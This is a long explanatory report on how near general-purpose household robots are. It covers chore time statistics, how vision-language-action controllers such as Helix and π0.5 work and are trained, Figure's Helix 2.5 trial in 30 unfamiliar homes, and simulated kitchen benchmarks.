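# General-purpose household robots: how near they are, and the gaps in dexterity and reliability

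## What general domestic work demands of a robot

A general-purpose household robot can do most of the chores in an ordinary home, while a robot vacuum does one. Companies have begun to sell and rent robots they describe as general-purpose. In August 2026, Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* gave prices from $30 an hour for a cleaning visit to about $20,000 to buy a robot. How near we are to one that fits this definition depends on how much of the housework it has to do and how much human help it may have.

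### The work and the hours

International labour law defines domestic work by its place, the household, because the tasks vary so much between countries, but an engineer needs to know the tasks. Under the international classification of occupations, reproduced in World Of Taxonomy's *Domestic Cleaners and Helpers*, domestic cleaners sweep and wash floors, clean kitchens, bathrooms and toilets, wash dishes, wash and iron linen, and buy food and help to cook it. Domestic housekeepers, a related class described in TUCareers' *Domestic housekeepers*, also make beds, control the household's supplies and bandage minor injuries. For the American job, the US Labor Department's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, lists turning mattresses and emptying wastebaskets. It also lists "Request repair services and wait for repair workers to arrive," so the repairs themselves are outside the job.

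In a typical week, a paid housekeeper does laundry, dishes, cooking and tidying, cleans bathrooms and makes beds. General domestic work consists of these tasks and the small repairs that residents do themselves, such as tightening a hinge or clearing a blocked sink. Caring for children or frail relatives, gardening and driving are separate jobs.

The average American spends about nine hours a week on the core tasks in the list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with about 6,100 people aged 15 or over, who each described the previous day. The weekly hours below are seven times the 2025 daily averages in the Bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*.

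| Chore | Hours a week, average person | Share of people who do it on a given day | Time it takes them that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 3.9 | 62% | 55 min |
| Cleaning indoors | 2.3 | 23% | 1 h 23 min |
| Laundry | 1.2 | 16% | 1 h 3 min |
| Kitchen and food cleanup | 1.1 | 25% | 35 min |
| Putting away food and household items | 0.2 | 6% | 25 min |
| All housework and food work | 8.9 | | |
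| Indoor repairs, maintenance and decoration (outside the total) | 0.4 | 3% | 1 h 56 min |

Making beds, cleaning bathrooms and tidying are not listed separately and fall mostly under indoor cleaning. The overall average combines 5.7 hours for men and 12.0 for women. The survey records only a person's main activity, so laundry time excludes the time a washing machine runs while its owner watches television. A government shutdown also stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the Bureau gave later diaries more weight to compensate.

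Cooking takes up 44 percent of the nine hours. Laundry, which robotics laboratories often work on, takes up 13 percent, so a robot that did all of it would still leave most of the work undone. Repairs differ from the other tasks in the table because few people do one on any given day, and those who do spend almost two hours on it. Reported times for repairs also vary far more from person to person than times for cooking, according to *Why Automate This?* (2025), a study of which activities people want robots to take over. A robot can practise washing dishes every evening, but its next repair will probably be one it has never done.

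People's wishes for such a machine are just as varied. To build *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a test suite for household robots, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 Americans to rate about 2,000 activities on a ten-point scale by how much they would like a robot to do them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. In between were around 200 kinds of cleaning and more than 200 kinds of cooking, and no short list of tasks would satisfy most people.

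Housekeeping requires little schooling or training, but it is physically demanding. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Maids and housekeeping cleaners*, 71 percent of these jobs have no minimum education requirement, and O*NET puts the training at a few days to a few months. Housekeepers stand for 98 percent of the working day, more than 95 percent have to work in low postures, and about 88 percent are exposed to wetness. A robot that replaces them has to reach the floor behind a toilet and the back of a high cupboard, and withstand splashes.

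### What a factory has and a home lacks

Robots have assembled cars with great precision for decades, in factories that engineers built around them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, without anyone moving the car. In a home, the chairs are in new places every evening, and residents buy new pans or a different duvet and will not want to retrain the robot each time.

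Objects are harder for a robot to deal with than furniture. Li and colleagues needed more than 1,900 categories of object to describe their 1,000 activities, and a single activity involved between 3 and 47 objects. Most categories appeared in only a few activities. Teaching a robot the hundred most common household objects is therefore not enough, because the rare ones are spread across all the chores. Rivière and Denain point out that the same object can also change condition. A dishwasher may be nearly full or nearly empty, and food on a plate may be fresh or dried hard.

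Warehouses have come closest to dealing with variety of this kind. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows goods that range from books to bags of sweets, and roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99 percent. The warehouse makes the work easier, because the arm operates in a zone that people do not enter and calls for a human worker when it cannot handle an item. A home has no such zone, so a young child may be standing beside the robot. The adult who would have to free it from a tangle of cable is untrained and may be out.

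Speed matters less in a home. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots typically work three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that does the dishes while its owner is at work could be five times slower and just as useful. They add that success on each task matters less in a home than range and robustness. That seems right for folding shirts, where a mistake does little harm, but doubtful for handling a pan of hot oil, where a mistake could injure someone.

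### Clearing a table

Clearing the table after dinner is enough to introduce the few terms researchers use to describe household robots. Four people have finished eating and left the room. The table still has plates, glasses, cutlery, a half-full serving dish and a phone on it. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base has to put the dishes in the dishwasher and the leftovers in the fridge, and leave the phone alone.

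A robot's *policy* is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Today it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and sends commands to the joints many times a second.

Each independent way a joint or hand can move is a *degree of freedom*. An elbow has one. To put a plate at any point in space and at any angle, an arm needs at least six, three for position and three for angle, and the gripper adds at least one more. Each is another number that the policy has to get right at every moment, so engineers often reduce how many there are. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022), which presented an influential laundry system, described the pose of each gripper with three numbers, two for its place on the workbench and one for its rotation. That is enough for a shirt on a flat bench, but it would not be enough for picking up a wine glass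 from behind a jug.

In *teleoperation*, a person controls the robot from a distance, for instance with a headset and hand controllers. Companies use it to clear a table when the policy cannot, and to record examples for training the policy. A video of a robot clearing a table is therefore weak evidence of the policy's ability unless the viewer knows whether a person was controlling the robot.

The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. A robot that puts nine items in the dishwasher and drops a glass on the floor has failed. Avigal and colleagues reported 93 percent for folding T-shirts, or 14 folds out of 15, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent. The rate also depends heavily on how researchers count. In this study, three reviewers judged each result by majority vote, and the team left out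 runs that stopped early because the software failed to plan a motion. That is reasonable in a study of folding, but a resident would count those runs as failures.

An *intervention* occurs when a person must step in, on site or remotely, to rescue or stop the robot. If a fork jams in the cutlery basket and a remote operator frees it, the table still gets cleared, but with one intervention. Two companies' robots may clear tables equally well but need very different numbers of interventions.

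Clearing the table is also a *long-horizon task*, meaning it has many dependent steps. The robot has to open the dishwasher, then scrape each plate, then rack it. Errors accumulate over these steps. If the robot moves each of ten items correctly 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it clears the whole table in only about 60 percent of attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### Vacuum cleaners, towels and Moravec's paradox

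The robot vacuum, the one household robot that has succeeded on a large scale, avoids nearly all of these demands. It rolls across a flat floor and doesn't have to hold anything. If it misses a patch one day, it will probably cover it the next. It shows that one way around the difficulty is to pick a chore where mistakes hardly matter. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion, and they read the popularity of such limited machines as a sign of strong demand for better ones.

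Laundry is difficult for robots because cloth has no fixed shape. In 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel, programmed a two-armed robot to take towels of different sizes from a heap and fold them, though it had never handled those towels before. Maitin-Shepard told Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, that standard factory techniques could fold a towel that started in a known position. The hard part was getting a crumpled towel into that position.

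The robot lifted a towel, turned it in front of two cameras and looked for corners, where two edges meet. The software distinguished edges from folds by looking for the slightly sharper curve of an edge. Once the robot held two neighbouring corners, it untwisted the towel, checked the result and folded. If the check failed and the robot could not correct the error, it dropped the towel and began again. It folded 50 towels out of 50, taking about 20 minutes each, according to MIT Technology Review's *From the Labs* (2010).

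The robot spent about half of that time looking for corners. In the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011), Abbeel explained that matching the pixels of two images took two to three seconds. The robot needed so many viewpoints that it might spend five minutes finding one corner, and then it had to find another. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the time later fell to a minute and a half, but that the robot could still fail on a balled-up sock or an inside-out baby suit. By 2022 Avigal and colleagues had a learned system that folded a crumpled T-shirt in under two minutes, after training on 4,300 actions with a single shirt. Its success rate was 80 percent with a second T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness. For a towel, the team first had to add 20 pictures of smooth towels to the training data, because the software did not recognise a flat towel as ready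 to fold. All this took place on a clear bench under a fixed camera.

A chore that a child can do had thus occupied good laboratories for more than a decade. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to play checkers or pass an intelligence test like an adult, but would struggle, and perhaps fail, to make it see and move about as well as a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect them, while abstract reasoning is recent and only feels hard. The job requirements for housekeepers fit this idea well. Employers ask for almost no qualifications because nearly every adult has already learned the difficult part.

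Moravec's paradox helps explain why household robots have come late, but it is a weaker guide to the future and can't be used to predict when they will arrive. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that nobody has tested it, and the impression that it holds may come from selection. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers and mostly avoid those that are hard for both. The tasks left are mainly easy for one and hard for the other, which makes difficulty look reversed. Recognising objects in photographs was a stock example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning abruptly improved computers' performance using ideas that largely predated Moravec's book. The same could happen with folding and scrubbing.

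### Three senses of "near at hand"

People who disagree about that date often have different machines in mind. One is an *assisted product*, a robot that a household can buy or hire today or soon. It gets chores done because a remote operator watches through its cameras and takes over when the policy fails. The most useful measure is how much human labour each hour of robot work requires. If an operator steers the whole time, the customer has in effect hired a remote cleaner, and the sale is not evidence of how well the policy works.

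A *chore robot* does a handful of tasks, such as clearing the table, loading the dishwasher and folding the washing, without supervision in homes its developers have never visited. The robot vacuum already meets this standard for its single chore. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean on its own, with better than 90 percent reliability, would find a large consumer market even at around $20,000. At 90 percent, one job in ten goes wrong, so the chores would have to be ones where a resident can fix a failure in a minute. A robot's success rate over weeks in many unfamiliar homes, with every intervention counted, would show whether it meets the standard.

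The *general servant* is the robot of the popular imagination, one that a household trusts to do most of its housework unsupervised. It would have to take over most of the nine hours a week, including cooking, since that makes up 44 percent of them. It would also face tasks it had not been trained on while alone in the house with the stove on, and its owner would need good reason to believe that it would stop when a task was beyond its abilities.

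## How a learned controller turns camera images into movement

An assisted product, a chore robot and a general servant would all need a policy, which most developers now build by training a neural network to copy people. The usual design is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, which can already recognise a dishwasher and interpret a request to empty it, and train it further to output movements. *Helix*, which controls the humanoid robots of the Californian company Figure, is a useful example because Figure has published the speed and job of each layer. *Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure extended the controller a year later from the upper body to the whole robot.

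### One control cycle

When someone tells a robot standing at the dinner table to put the glasses in the dishwasher, its cameras capture the table, and sensors in its body report the position of its wrists and fingers (*proprioception*). The images, readings and instruction go to a layer called System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). System 2 runs seven to nine times a second. It condenses whatever in the scene matters for the instruction into one list of numbers and stores the list where the next layer can read it, but does not output any movement itself.

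That layer, System 1, has only 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It combines the latest list with more recent camera images and outputs targets for the robot's body. In the original Helix, these targets covered 35 degrees of freedom in the wrists, fingers, torso and head. In Helix 02 they also cover the legs, and System 1 also receives images from cameras in the palms and readings from touch sensors in the fingertips.

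A humanoid that leans over a table to reach a glass shifts its weight, so Helix 02 has a third layer, System 0, for balance. This network of 10 million parameters runs 1,000 times a second. It takes in the state of every joint and the motion of the body, then sends the motors commands that follow System 1's targets while keeping the robot upright. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

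In the eighth of a second that System 2 needs for one pass, System 1 issues about 25 sets of targets and System 0 about 125 sets of motor commands. If the glass slides during that time, System 1 can correct the hand while System 2's output is still based on an older picture. To prepare for this lag, Figure trained Systems 1 and 2 with the same delay between their inputs as on the robot. In a Figure video, Helix 02 unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, completing 61 actions without intervention, but the company gave no success rate for the task.

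A robot on wheels doesn't need a balance layer. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues) describes a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence built for wheeled robots with two arms. One model does the work of System 2 and System 1. It first writes the next step as text, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes the movement for that step. The output is an *action chunk*, 50 targets that cover one second. Simple controllers then push each joint towards its target, with more force the further the joint has to go. No other software plans a path or checks for collisions, so avoiding the jug depends entirely on what the network has learned.

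Chunks keep the arm moving smoothly while the network computes, but the robot is then acting on slightly old information. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes the successor model, in which the robot carries out only 15 or 25 of a chunk's 50 steps before it switches to a new chunk. Those steps take a third to half a second on most of the robots.

### Learning by imitation

To train a VLA, developers record people teleoperating robots. Each moment of a recording pairs what the robot sensed with what the person made it do next. Training adjusts the network to make the person's movement as probable as possible, given the images and the instruction. Figure generated most of its instructions by giving each clip to a vision-language model and asking what command would have produced the action in it.

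Human operators do the same task in different ways. If half of them reach for a glass to the left of a jug and half to the right, a network trained to minimise its average error will steer towards the middle and hit the jug. Figure trained the original Helix with this kind of error minimisation, called regression. Physical Intelligence uses *flow matching*, which lets a network learn both routes without blending them.

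Flow matching trains the network to turn random noise into a movement. During training, the developers take a demonstrated movement *a*, draw some random noise *ω* of the same size, and mix them:

*a*<sub>τ</sub> = τ*a* + (1 − τ)*ω*

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and has to predict the difference *ω* − *a*. The robot has no demonstration to start from, so the program draws fresh noise, uses the network to predict the difference, subtracts a small part of that difference from the noise, and repeats. For one joint, the noise might be −10 degrees and the right target 30 degrees. The difference is −40 degrees, and subtracting a tenth of it in each of ten steps, the number π0.5 uses, brings the joint to 30. Noise that starts nearer one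 route tends to end there, so the robot passes the jug on the left or on the right.

Flow matching is quick to run but slow to train. Black and colleagues therefore first compressed movements into symbols and trained π0.5 to predict them one after another, as a chatbot predicts words. In a second, shorter phase, they added a small network that produces movements by flow matching.

A *world-action model* (WAM) learns to predict both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a WAM with linked branches for video and movement. In the simpler version, the movement branch uses only the current view, and practice at predicting the future helps the model learn how objects behave. In the other version, the movement branch can also use the predicted future. Training a VLA requires a record of which movement followed each image, but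 a WAM can learn from any clear video of someone washing up, even without hand measurements.

π0.7 borrows part of this idea. A separate image model draws the scene as it should look at the end of the current step, and the VLA receives the picture as part of its instruction. "Open the fridge door" leaves out how to grip the handle, and the picture shows it. The robot requests a new picture every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

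### Where the examples come from

Teleoperation gives the most direct examples, but recording an hour of them takes at least an hour of both a robot's and an operator's time. *EgoDex* (2025), which presents a set of first-person videos with measured hand positions, names this dependence on physical robots as the bottleneck. Broader jobs have mostly required more recordings. In Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough for handling packages, while the original Helix was trained on about 500 hours of them to pick up and put away household objects. According to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the company taught Helix 02 to open doors and push furniture by adding data, without changing its core algorithm. This makes a new chore straightforward to add once someone has collected the examples.

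Training a controller in simulation is much cheaper than training it on real robots. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion converted to the robot's joints. The network practised copying these motions in over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel. Engineers varied the conditions between environments so that the network would also work in the real world. The doctoral thesis *Scalable Sim to Real Learning for General Purpose Humanoid Skills* also describes using human motion to show the robot how to move and simulation to provide the large amount of practice. Simulation suits balance because engineers know the robot's weight and joints precisely, but a crumpled duvet or a plate of dried egg is much harder to simulate accurately.

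The third option is to mix. Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of data with wheeled robots in about 100 homes, but this made up only 2.4 percent of the examples in π0.5's first training phase. The rest came from arms fixed to tables in many other homes, from robots of various types in laboratories, and from captioned images and questions on the web. To see what each source contributed, the company trained versions without it and told the robot to put particular objects away. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the share of objects that ended up in the right place:

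| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The model trained on the full mixture did better on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones, so the two tests were probably not equally hard, and small differences in the table mean little. The drop from 94 to 31 percent is too large to dismiss. Most of the training data π0.5 needed to handle new things came from robots of a different shape. Web data mattered for recognising unfamiliar objects, but leaving it out made no significant difference in the same team's tests of whole cleaning tasks.

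π0.7 takes in still more, including first-person video of people, failed attempts and runs by earlier models. A policy that simply imitated all of this would imitate the failures too. Ai and colleagues attached labels to the recordings, giving their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, its prompt always asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

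Researchers tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained models with and without labels on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of the recordings, and on all of them. Models without labels could get worse as poorer recordings were added, while models with labels kept improving. Developers can therefore keep data they would once have thrown away, including data the robot collects on the job.

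Training data from one robot can also help control another. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The model had trained on plenty of laundry recordings from smaller arms, but none from these. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for ten expert teleoperators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms.

### The data gap and video of people

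Even a generous mixture of robot training data is small compared with the text used to train a chatbot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the SpeedFolding team, made this comparison in *Science Robotics* in August 2025, estimating that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is 876 million hours, about 1.8 million times the 500 hours of data used to train the original Helix.

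Goldberg doubted that the available shortcuts would close the gap soon. Simulation works well for walking and acrobatics but poorly for handling objects, online video does not give the exact 3D positions of hands, and teleoperation is slow. He proposed using conventional engineering to make robots dependable at narrow jobs first, so that they can collect data while earning revenue. He has a stake in this approach because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots.

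His figure shows the size of the problem better than it predicts how long a solution will take, because nobody knows how many hours of reading are worth an hour of movement. A VLA also starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text and images, so it doesn't need robot data to learn what a dishwasher is.

The main alternative to robot demonstrations has been to film people. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, an asset manager that owns over 100,000 homes, to record residents' ordinary activity from their own point of view. Using only such video, Figure trained Helix to walk through cluttered rooms on commands such as "Go water the plants", but it did not report a success rate. Walking is also the easiest skill to transfer this way, because the network outputs only forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, while controlling a pair of hands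 takes dozens of numbers.

Figure's next step was an app that pays people to film themselves working. *Introducing Index* reports more than 44,000 weekly users, 16 million videos and $15 million in payments, or a little under a dollar per video. Each 1,000 hours of video contains 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. The company screens the uploads for quality and fraud, removes near-duplicates, balances the mix of tasks and adds captions.

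People upload 30 minutes of video to Index every second, or 4.9 years' worth a day. At that rate, Index would reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 55 years. If uploads grew a hundredfold, as Figure plans, it would take under seven months. These estimates count all uploaded video, and Figure does not say how much passes the screening.

Figure trained its next model, Helix 2.5, on Index from scratch, without the vision-language model it had used as a starting point for Helix 02, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. It then fine-tuned the model on robot tasks. To test whether more video kept helping, the company trained four models of the same size on amounts of data spanning an eightfold range. The error in predicting robot movements fell so regularly that Figure could forecast the largest model's error to within 0.54 percent, 智东西 reported in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling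 Law* (2026).

Two other projects support the same conclusion. *EgoScale* (2026) combined a large amount of human video with a small amount of matched human and robot data, and its robot could then learn an unfamiliar task for a many-jointed hand from one demonstration. Generalist AI, which has 270,000 hours of real manipulation recordings, declares in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company also found that error fell predictably with more data. However, its collection is over 3,000 times smaller than Goldberg's yardstick, and prediction error does not measure how often a robot succeeds at a chore such as folding towels. Figure did also measure success at chores in unfamiliar homes, and its model did far better with Index than without it.

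Results from controlled studies are more modest. In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the π0.5 model on a mixture of robot data and human video, treating human hands as another type of robot. In one task, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour. Adding the video roughly doubled performance across four such tasks. The gain depended on pretraining with robot data. Models with little or no robot pretraining formed quite different internal representations of human and robot scenes and learned little from the video. Broader robot pretraining made those representations more similar.

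Sun and colleagues compared different amounts and kinds of video. Their robot put objects in a basket in 60 percent of attempts in familiar conditions, 10 percent with new objects and none in new surroundings. Adding videos of people doing the task with the new objects raised success with those objects to 60 percent, and adding videos filmed in the new surroundings raised success there to 20 percent. All the rates are multiples of 10 percent, so the team probably made only a few attempts per condition.

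On a cloth-folding task, 500 human demonstrations made up for cutting the robot demonstrations from 300 to 100, but not for cutting them to 20. With 20, the policy worked only after the team also trained it on a large, varied collection of human video and about 90 hours of unrelated robot data. It then folded the cloth in 80 percent of attempts in familiar conditions.

Variety in the training video helped less than Figure's emphasis on it suggests. In simulated tests, Sun and colleagues' model scored 7.8 for generalisation after training on 4,000 hours of video of the 500 most common tasks, but 7.0 after 12,000 hours covering 6,000 tasks. It was also less precise after training on the broader set. Video of people does seem to reduce the need for robot data, especially for coping with new objects, but so far every success at handling objects has also needed some robot recordings.

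### Where imitation breaks down

A policy trained on good demonstrations learns what to do in the situations that good demonstrators get into. If it grips a plate slightly too near the edge, the next camera image is a little unlike anything in its training, so its next movement is a little worse, and the image after that is even less familiar. If the policy never recovers from a slip, an early one spoils more of the task than a late one. The expected number of bad decisions then grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so a chore twice as long has about four times as many.

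A controller can learn to recover from mistakes if its training data includes examples of recovery. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed runs and on recordings in which a person took over from a struggling robot. 智东西 noted that in one of Figure's Helix 2.5 videos, the robot missed an object on the floor and tried again from another angle. Recovery examples help only when the problem resembles something in the training data.

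Memory is a second weakness. π0.5 receives only the current camera images and the current state of its body. This matters less when the robot can see what has already been done, as with a half-empty dishwasher rack, but it matters a great deal after the robot salts soup, because the soup looks the same. π0.7 adds up to six past images at one-second intervals, which cover only a few seconds. A higher-level policy can also take in a list of the steps already given. With these additions, π0.7 matched models specially trained for tasks that need memory, such as finding a hidden object, but those tests are far shorter than an evening's housework.

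Most of these models also have no direct sense of force, though Helix 02 has fingertip sensors. π0.5 receives its joint positions as input, but not touch readings or the targets it last sent. A gripper stuck against a tight lid and one paused beside it can therefore give the policy almost the same inputs. π0.5 also outputs positions, so it controls how hard the robot pushes only indirectly, through how far a joint lags behind its target. Human video doesn't help, because a camera records where a person's fingers go but not how hard they press.

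## Doing chores in a home the robot has never seen

A policy that learned by imitation copes badly with situations outside its training, and a stranger's bedroom presents many of them. The bed may be lower than any in the training data, the duvet may be heavier, and a wardrobe may block one side. For Helix 02, Figure avoided this problem by collecting data in the places where the robot would work. In September 2026 it tested its Figure 03 humanoid, running a new controller called Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes and called this kind of generalisation the "holy grail" of robotics.

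### Thirty rented homes

The robot had three chores to do. 박정환 (2026) wrote *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* for a Korean forum of machine-learning developers, taking the rules and the counts from Figure's announcement.

| Chore | What counted as done | Time limit | What differed between homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | Toys, furniture, floors, lighting |
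| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | Size and thickness of towels, height and friction of the surface |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | Bedding material, bed height and frame, space around the bed |

Before each trial, people threw the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put the towels down without arranging them, and messed up the bed. The sofa, bed and folding surface belonged to the home. Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, and had an AI model and then a human reviewer check that none of them appeared in the data for the three chores.

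Even a well-folded towel counted as a failure if it missed the basket. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Figure used one fixed policy per chore in all 30 homes and did not use results from those homes to choose the policies.

For comparison, Figure ran a second set of policies with the same network design, training method and examples of the three chores. The only difference was that these policies started from random weights, while Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of video of people at work.

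| Chore | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9 percent, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3 percent. With 420 trials, chance alone could move the 56 percent by about five points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because there were 14 trials per home on average and one awkward bed can spoil several of them.

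Putting away toys looks like the hardest chore mainly because there are so many of them, and errors accumulate from one toy to the next, as they do in clearing a table. If the toys don't affect one another, a success rate of 40 percent over 14 toys means that the robot put away about 94 percent of individual toys. For towels, 62 percent over four items means about 89 percent each. These are rough estimates, since a robot that struggles with one towel on a slippery table will probably struggle with the next, but they suggest that the robot was already better with a single toy than with a single towel.

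### What "zero-shot" covered

Figure described the trial as zero-shot. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore on examples recorded elsewhere. The trial therefore did not test whether one policy could do all three chores, or whether any of the policies could do a fourth.

According to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 had trained on all three behaviours, and Figure was testing whether they carry over to new homes and objects. One could still object that the result is not generalisation, because the robot had already practised folding towels.

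The results of the comparison policies partly answer the objection. These policies had the same practice at the same chores but failed 92 percent of the time, so the practice alone was not enough to make a chore work anywhere. Something in the video of people helped the robot apply what it had practised to rooms it had not seen, which is generalisation in an ordinary sense.

The improvement from 8 to 56 percent compares Index with no pretraining, but hardly anyone building a household robot would start from random weights. A policy that started from a vision-language model, as Helix 02 did, and had the same chore data would have been a stronger baseline. The advantage of Index over this usual method could be much smaller than 48 points.

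The objection holds for new chores, since a household that wanted its robot to empty the dishwasher would have to wait until Figure had collected examples of that too. The evidence is also narrow. All the homes were in one prosperous part of California, and Figure chose the chores, ran the trials and judged the results. Salvador (2026) concluded in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the results "leave a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work".

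### Other trials outside the laboratory

Physical Intelligence took its robots into unfamiliar homes well before Figure did. When they announced π0.5 in April 2025, Black and colleagues argued that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, and that a robot has to generalise at many levels. For example, it has to grip an unfamiliar spoon and also work out which drawer the spoon belongs in.

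The company tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in its training data. The wheeled robot was told to do chores such as cleaning the kitchen, making the bed or putting the laundry away. It completed some of these long-horizon tasks and recovered from some of its failures. This was an advance, because earlier policies had achieved almost nothing in unfamiliar kitchens. But three homes are too few to give a useful success rate for homes in general, and the robot's wheels, arms and chores all differed from Figure's, so the two trials do not show which robot is better.

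The successor, π0.7, followed instructions in new surroundings, including instructions for multi-step jobs with kitchen appliances. This is a broader test than Figure's, because the instruction and the appliance can change as well as the room. Figure's trial is stronger in that it covered more homes and gave no credit for partly finished tasks.

An outside group could settle how several companies' robots compare by testing them in the same unfamiliar homes. The closest work from 2026 is Rivière and Denain's assessment for Epoch AI, which rated household tasks on how reliably robots do them and how well they carry them over to new environments and objects. It used existing demonstrations and deployments, so it depends on what companies and laboratories chose to show.

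### Simulated kitchens

Testing in real homes is slow and expensive, and two laboratories can rarely test in the same ones. Simulation avoids both problems but is less realistic. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) combines 50 floor plans, copied from American homes for sale, with 50 sets of appliances and finishes to make 2,500 virtual kitchens. Ten more kitchens, with different appliances and surfaces, serve as unfamiliar ones. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, has 365 tasks, of which 65 need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and 300 combine several.

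The standard test uses 50 of these tasks. Eighteen require a single skill, 16 have several steps and appear in the training data, and the other 16 have several steps but do not appear in the training data. *Harness VLA* (2026) notes that "unseen" in this benchmark refers to the type of task, not the kitchen.

Nasiriany and colleagues ran one experiment in the ten unfamiliar kitchens. They trained GR00T N1.5, a VLA from the chip company NVIDIA, on the other 2,500 kitchens, then gave it varying numbers of demonstrations recorded in the ten test kitchens.

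| Training of GR00T N1.5 | Single-skill tasks | Multi-step, in general training | Multi-step, not in general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other kitchens only | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Plus 50 demonstrations per task in the test kitchens | 56.9% | 25.4% | 22.7% |
| Plus 500 demonstrations per task in the test kitchens | 68.5% | 40.6% | 42.1% |

The first row is the fair comparison with a robot on its first day in a home. In new kitchens, the policy could open a drawer or press a button about four times in ten, but it failed all 480 attempts at multi-step tasks it had practised. A version tested in the training kitchens succeeded at those tasks 9.6 percent of the time. The version that failed had also trained on a large amount of computer-generated data for single-skill tasks, so the kitchens were not the only difference between the two.

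Demonstrations on site helped a great deal, but they are a lot to ask of a household. The full set came to 208 hours of teleoperation, about 21 for each of the ten kitchens.

Policies have improved quickly since those experiments. *Axiom-0* (Shu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the public leaderboard as it stood on 3 October 2026 and added its own VLA, which beat every entry. Four of the rows show how far the field has moved.

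| Policy | Single-skill | Multi-step, in training | Multi-step, not in training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 39.6% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 16.9% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% | 46.6% |
| Paimon-0 | 79.3% | 55.8% | 36.7% | 58.1% |
| Axiom-0 | 86.2% | 60.1% | 37.6% | 62.3% |

The success rate on untrained combinations of skills rose from about 1% to more than a third. Better control did not guarantee this gain. ABot-M0.6 matched Paimon-0 on single skills and came close on trained combinations, but it nearly always failed on new ones.

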